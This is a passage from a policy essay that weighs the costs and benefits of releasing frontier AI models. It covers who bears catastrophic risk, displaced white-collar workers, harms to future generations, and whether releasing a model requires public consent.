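Indirect benefits might cover non-users' loss of $1.60 a year. A person who never uses a chatbot may still get cheaper goods or better medical care because other people do, and that could easily be worth more than the loss. At a 1-in-1,000 risk, the indirect benefit would have to exceed $16 a year. At a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction, it would have to exceed $1,300 a year, and compensating everyone fully would cost more than $10 trillion a year. The objection is much stronger against large risks than against small ones.

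#### People in other countries

National regulators may make the problem worse. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so only about $0.55 billion of the $13 billion in expected harm would fall on Americans. If half the benefits, $10 billion a year, went to Americans, a regulator who counted only Americans could approve a risk as high as 1 in 550. At that risk, the expected harm worldwide would be about $235 billion a year, nearly 12 times the model's total benefits.

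A test measured in dollars also gives poor people less influence, because they can pay less to avoid a risk and would accept less money to bear it. Some economists correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. If a dollar counts ten times as much for a person with a tenth of the income, a life valued at $1.3 million in a poorer country counts the same as one valued at $13 million in the United States. The weights would also make benefits to well-paid programmers count for less, so a model could fail the test even if the risk estimates stayed the same.

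#### Workers who lose out

Displaced workers can lose even if no catastrophe occurs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

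The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates also rose and companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

Other studies make it more likely that AI is at least part of the cause. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to that of less exposed workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, so higher interest rates alone are unlikely to explain the drop. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that new graduates with the most exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because some had moved to lower-paying industries.

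If AI caused a third of the 1.5 million gap, and each of those 500,000 people earned $20,000 a year less in another job, together they would lose $10 billion a year. American chatbot users gain about $183 billion, so AI as a whole would easily pass the compensation test. But passing the test doesn't mean that a graduate who can't find a first job receives any compensation.

Governments can actually compensate the people who lose here, because those people are alive and a tax office can identify them. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to relying on cash payments because plentiful jobs give workers more choice and better pay. A regulator could count such a programme in a model's favour, but only once someone had agreed to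 fund it.

#### People who are not yet born

Future people can't show what they would pay for safety through purchases or surveys today, so economists usually include them by estimating later benefits and harms and discounting them. At 3% a year, a death in 100 years counts for about a twentieth of a death today, so ten million deaths then would count as roughly 520,000 now. Weitzman found that fat-tailed uncertainty can readily outweigh the effect of discounting, because a large enough disaster still matters after it is discounted.

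Later generations would also inherit many of a model's benefits, including medicines and scientific knowledge, unlike a non-user who gets nothing. But they can't bargain over the risks that come with those benefits. A developer can publish a dangerous model in 2026 and keep the profits, while people born decades later still have to guard against its copies.

### Whether people have to agree

Unlike Häggström's taxi driver, AI developers have asked almost none of the people they may put at risk. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an operation that would probably help. On this view, a developer also needs permission, even if a calculation shows that people will benefit on average.

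Most large technologies impose risks on people without their consent. Aircraft pass over people who never fly, and coal-fired power stations pollute the air for people who buy their electricity elsewhere. If everyone affected had a veto, one person could stop almost any activity, including many that save lives. Banning a technology also imposes risks without consent, because patients who would have benefited from a new treatment didn't agree to go without it.

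That reply defeats a demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't show that a developer may decide alone. People tolerate traffic partly because most of them use the roads, impose similar risks on one another and can vote for lower speed limits. A pedestrian hit by a car can usually claim on the driver's insurance. These conditions don't fully hold for a frontier model. It can endanger people who have never used it and have no say over its release, and their losses could exceed what the developer can pay.

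Greenblatt suggested that a decision by an impartial and legitimate outside body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly representing the public, could substitute for individual consent. In Greenblatt's view, a company that published a model capable of helping amateurs make biological weapons would be acting aggressively towards everyone else unless such a body had made the decision. A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable and what the people who bear it should get in return. Experts can't settle those questions by measuring the risk more precisely.

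The developer could also compensate people for the risk. In the example with one billion users, sending $1.60 to each of seven billion people would be impractical, but the same $11.4 billion a year could pay for vaccine factories and disease monitoring in the countries that gain least from the model. These would also make the catastrophe less deadly.

An assembly in one country couldn't consent for people in another. If a country approves a model that could help start a pandemic, it can't meet ICRP's 1958 condition that its activities must not affect other countries.
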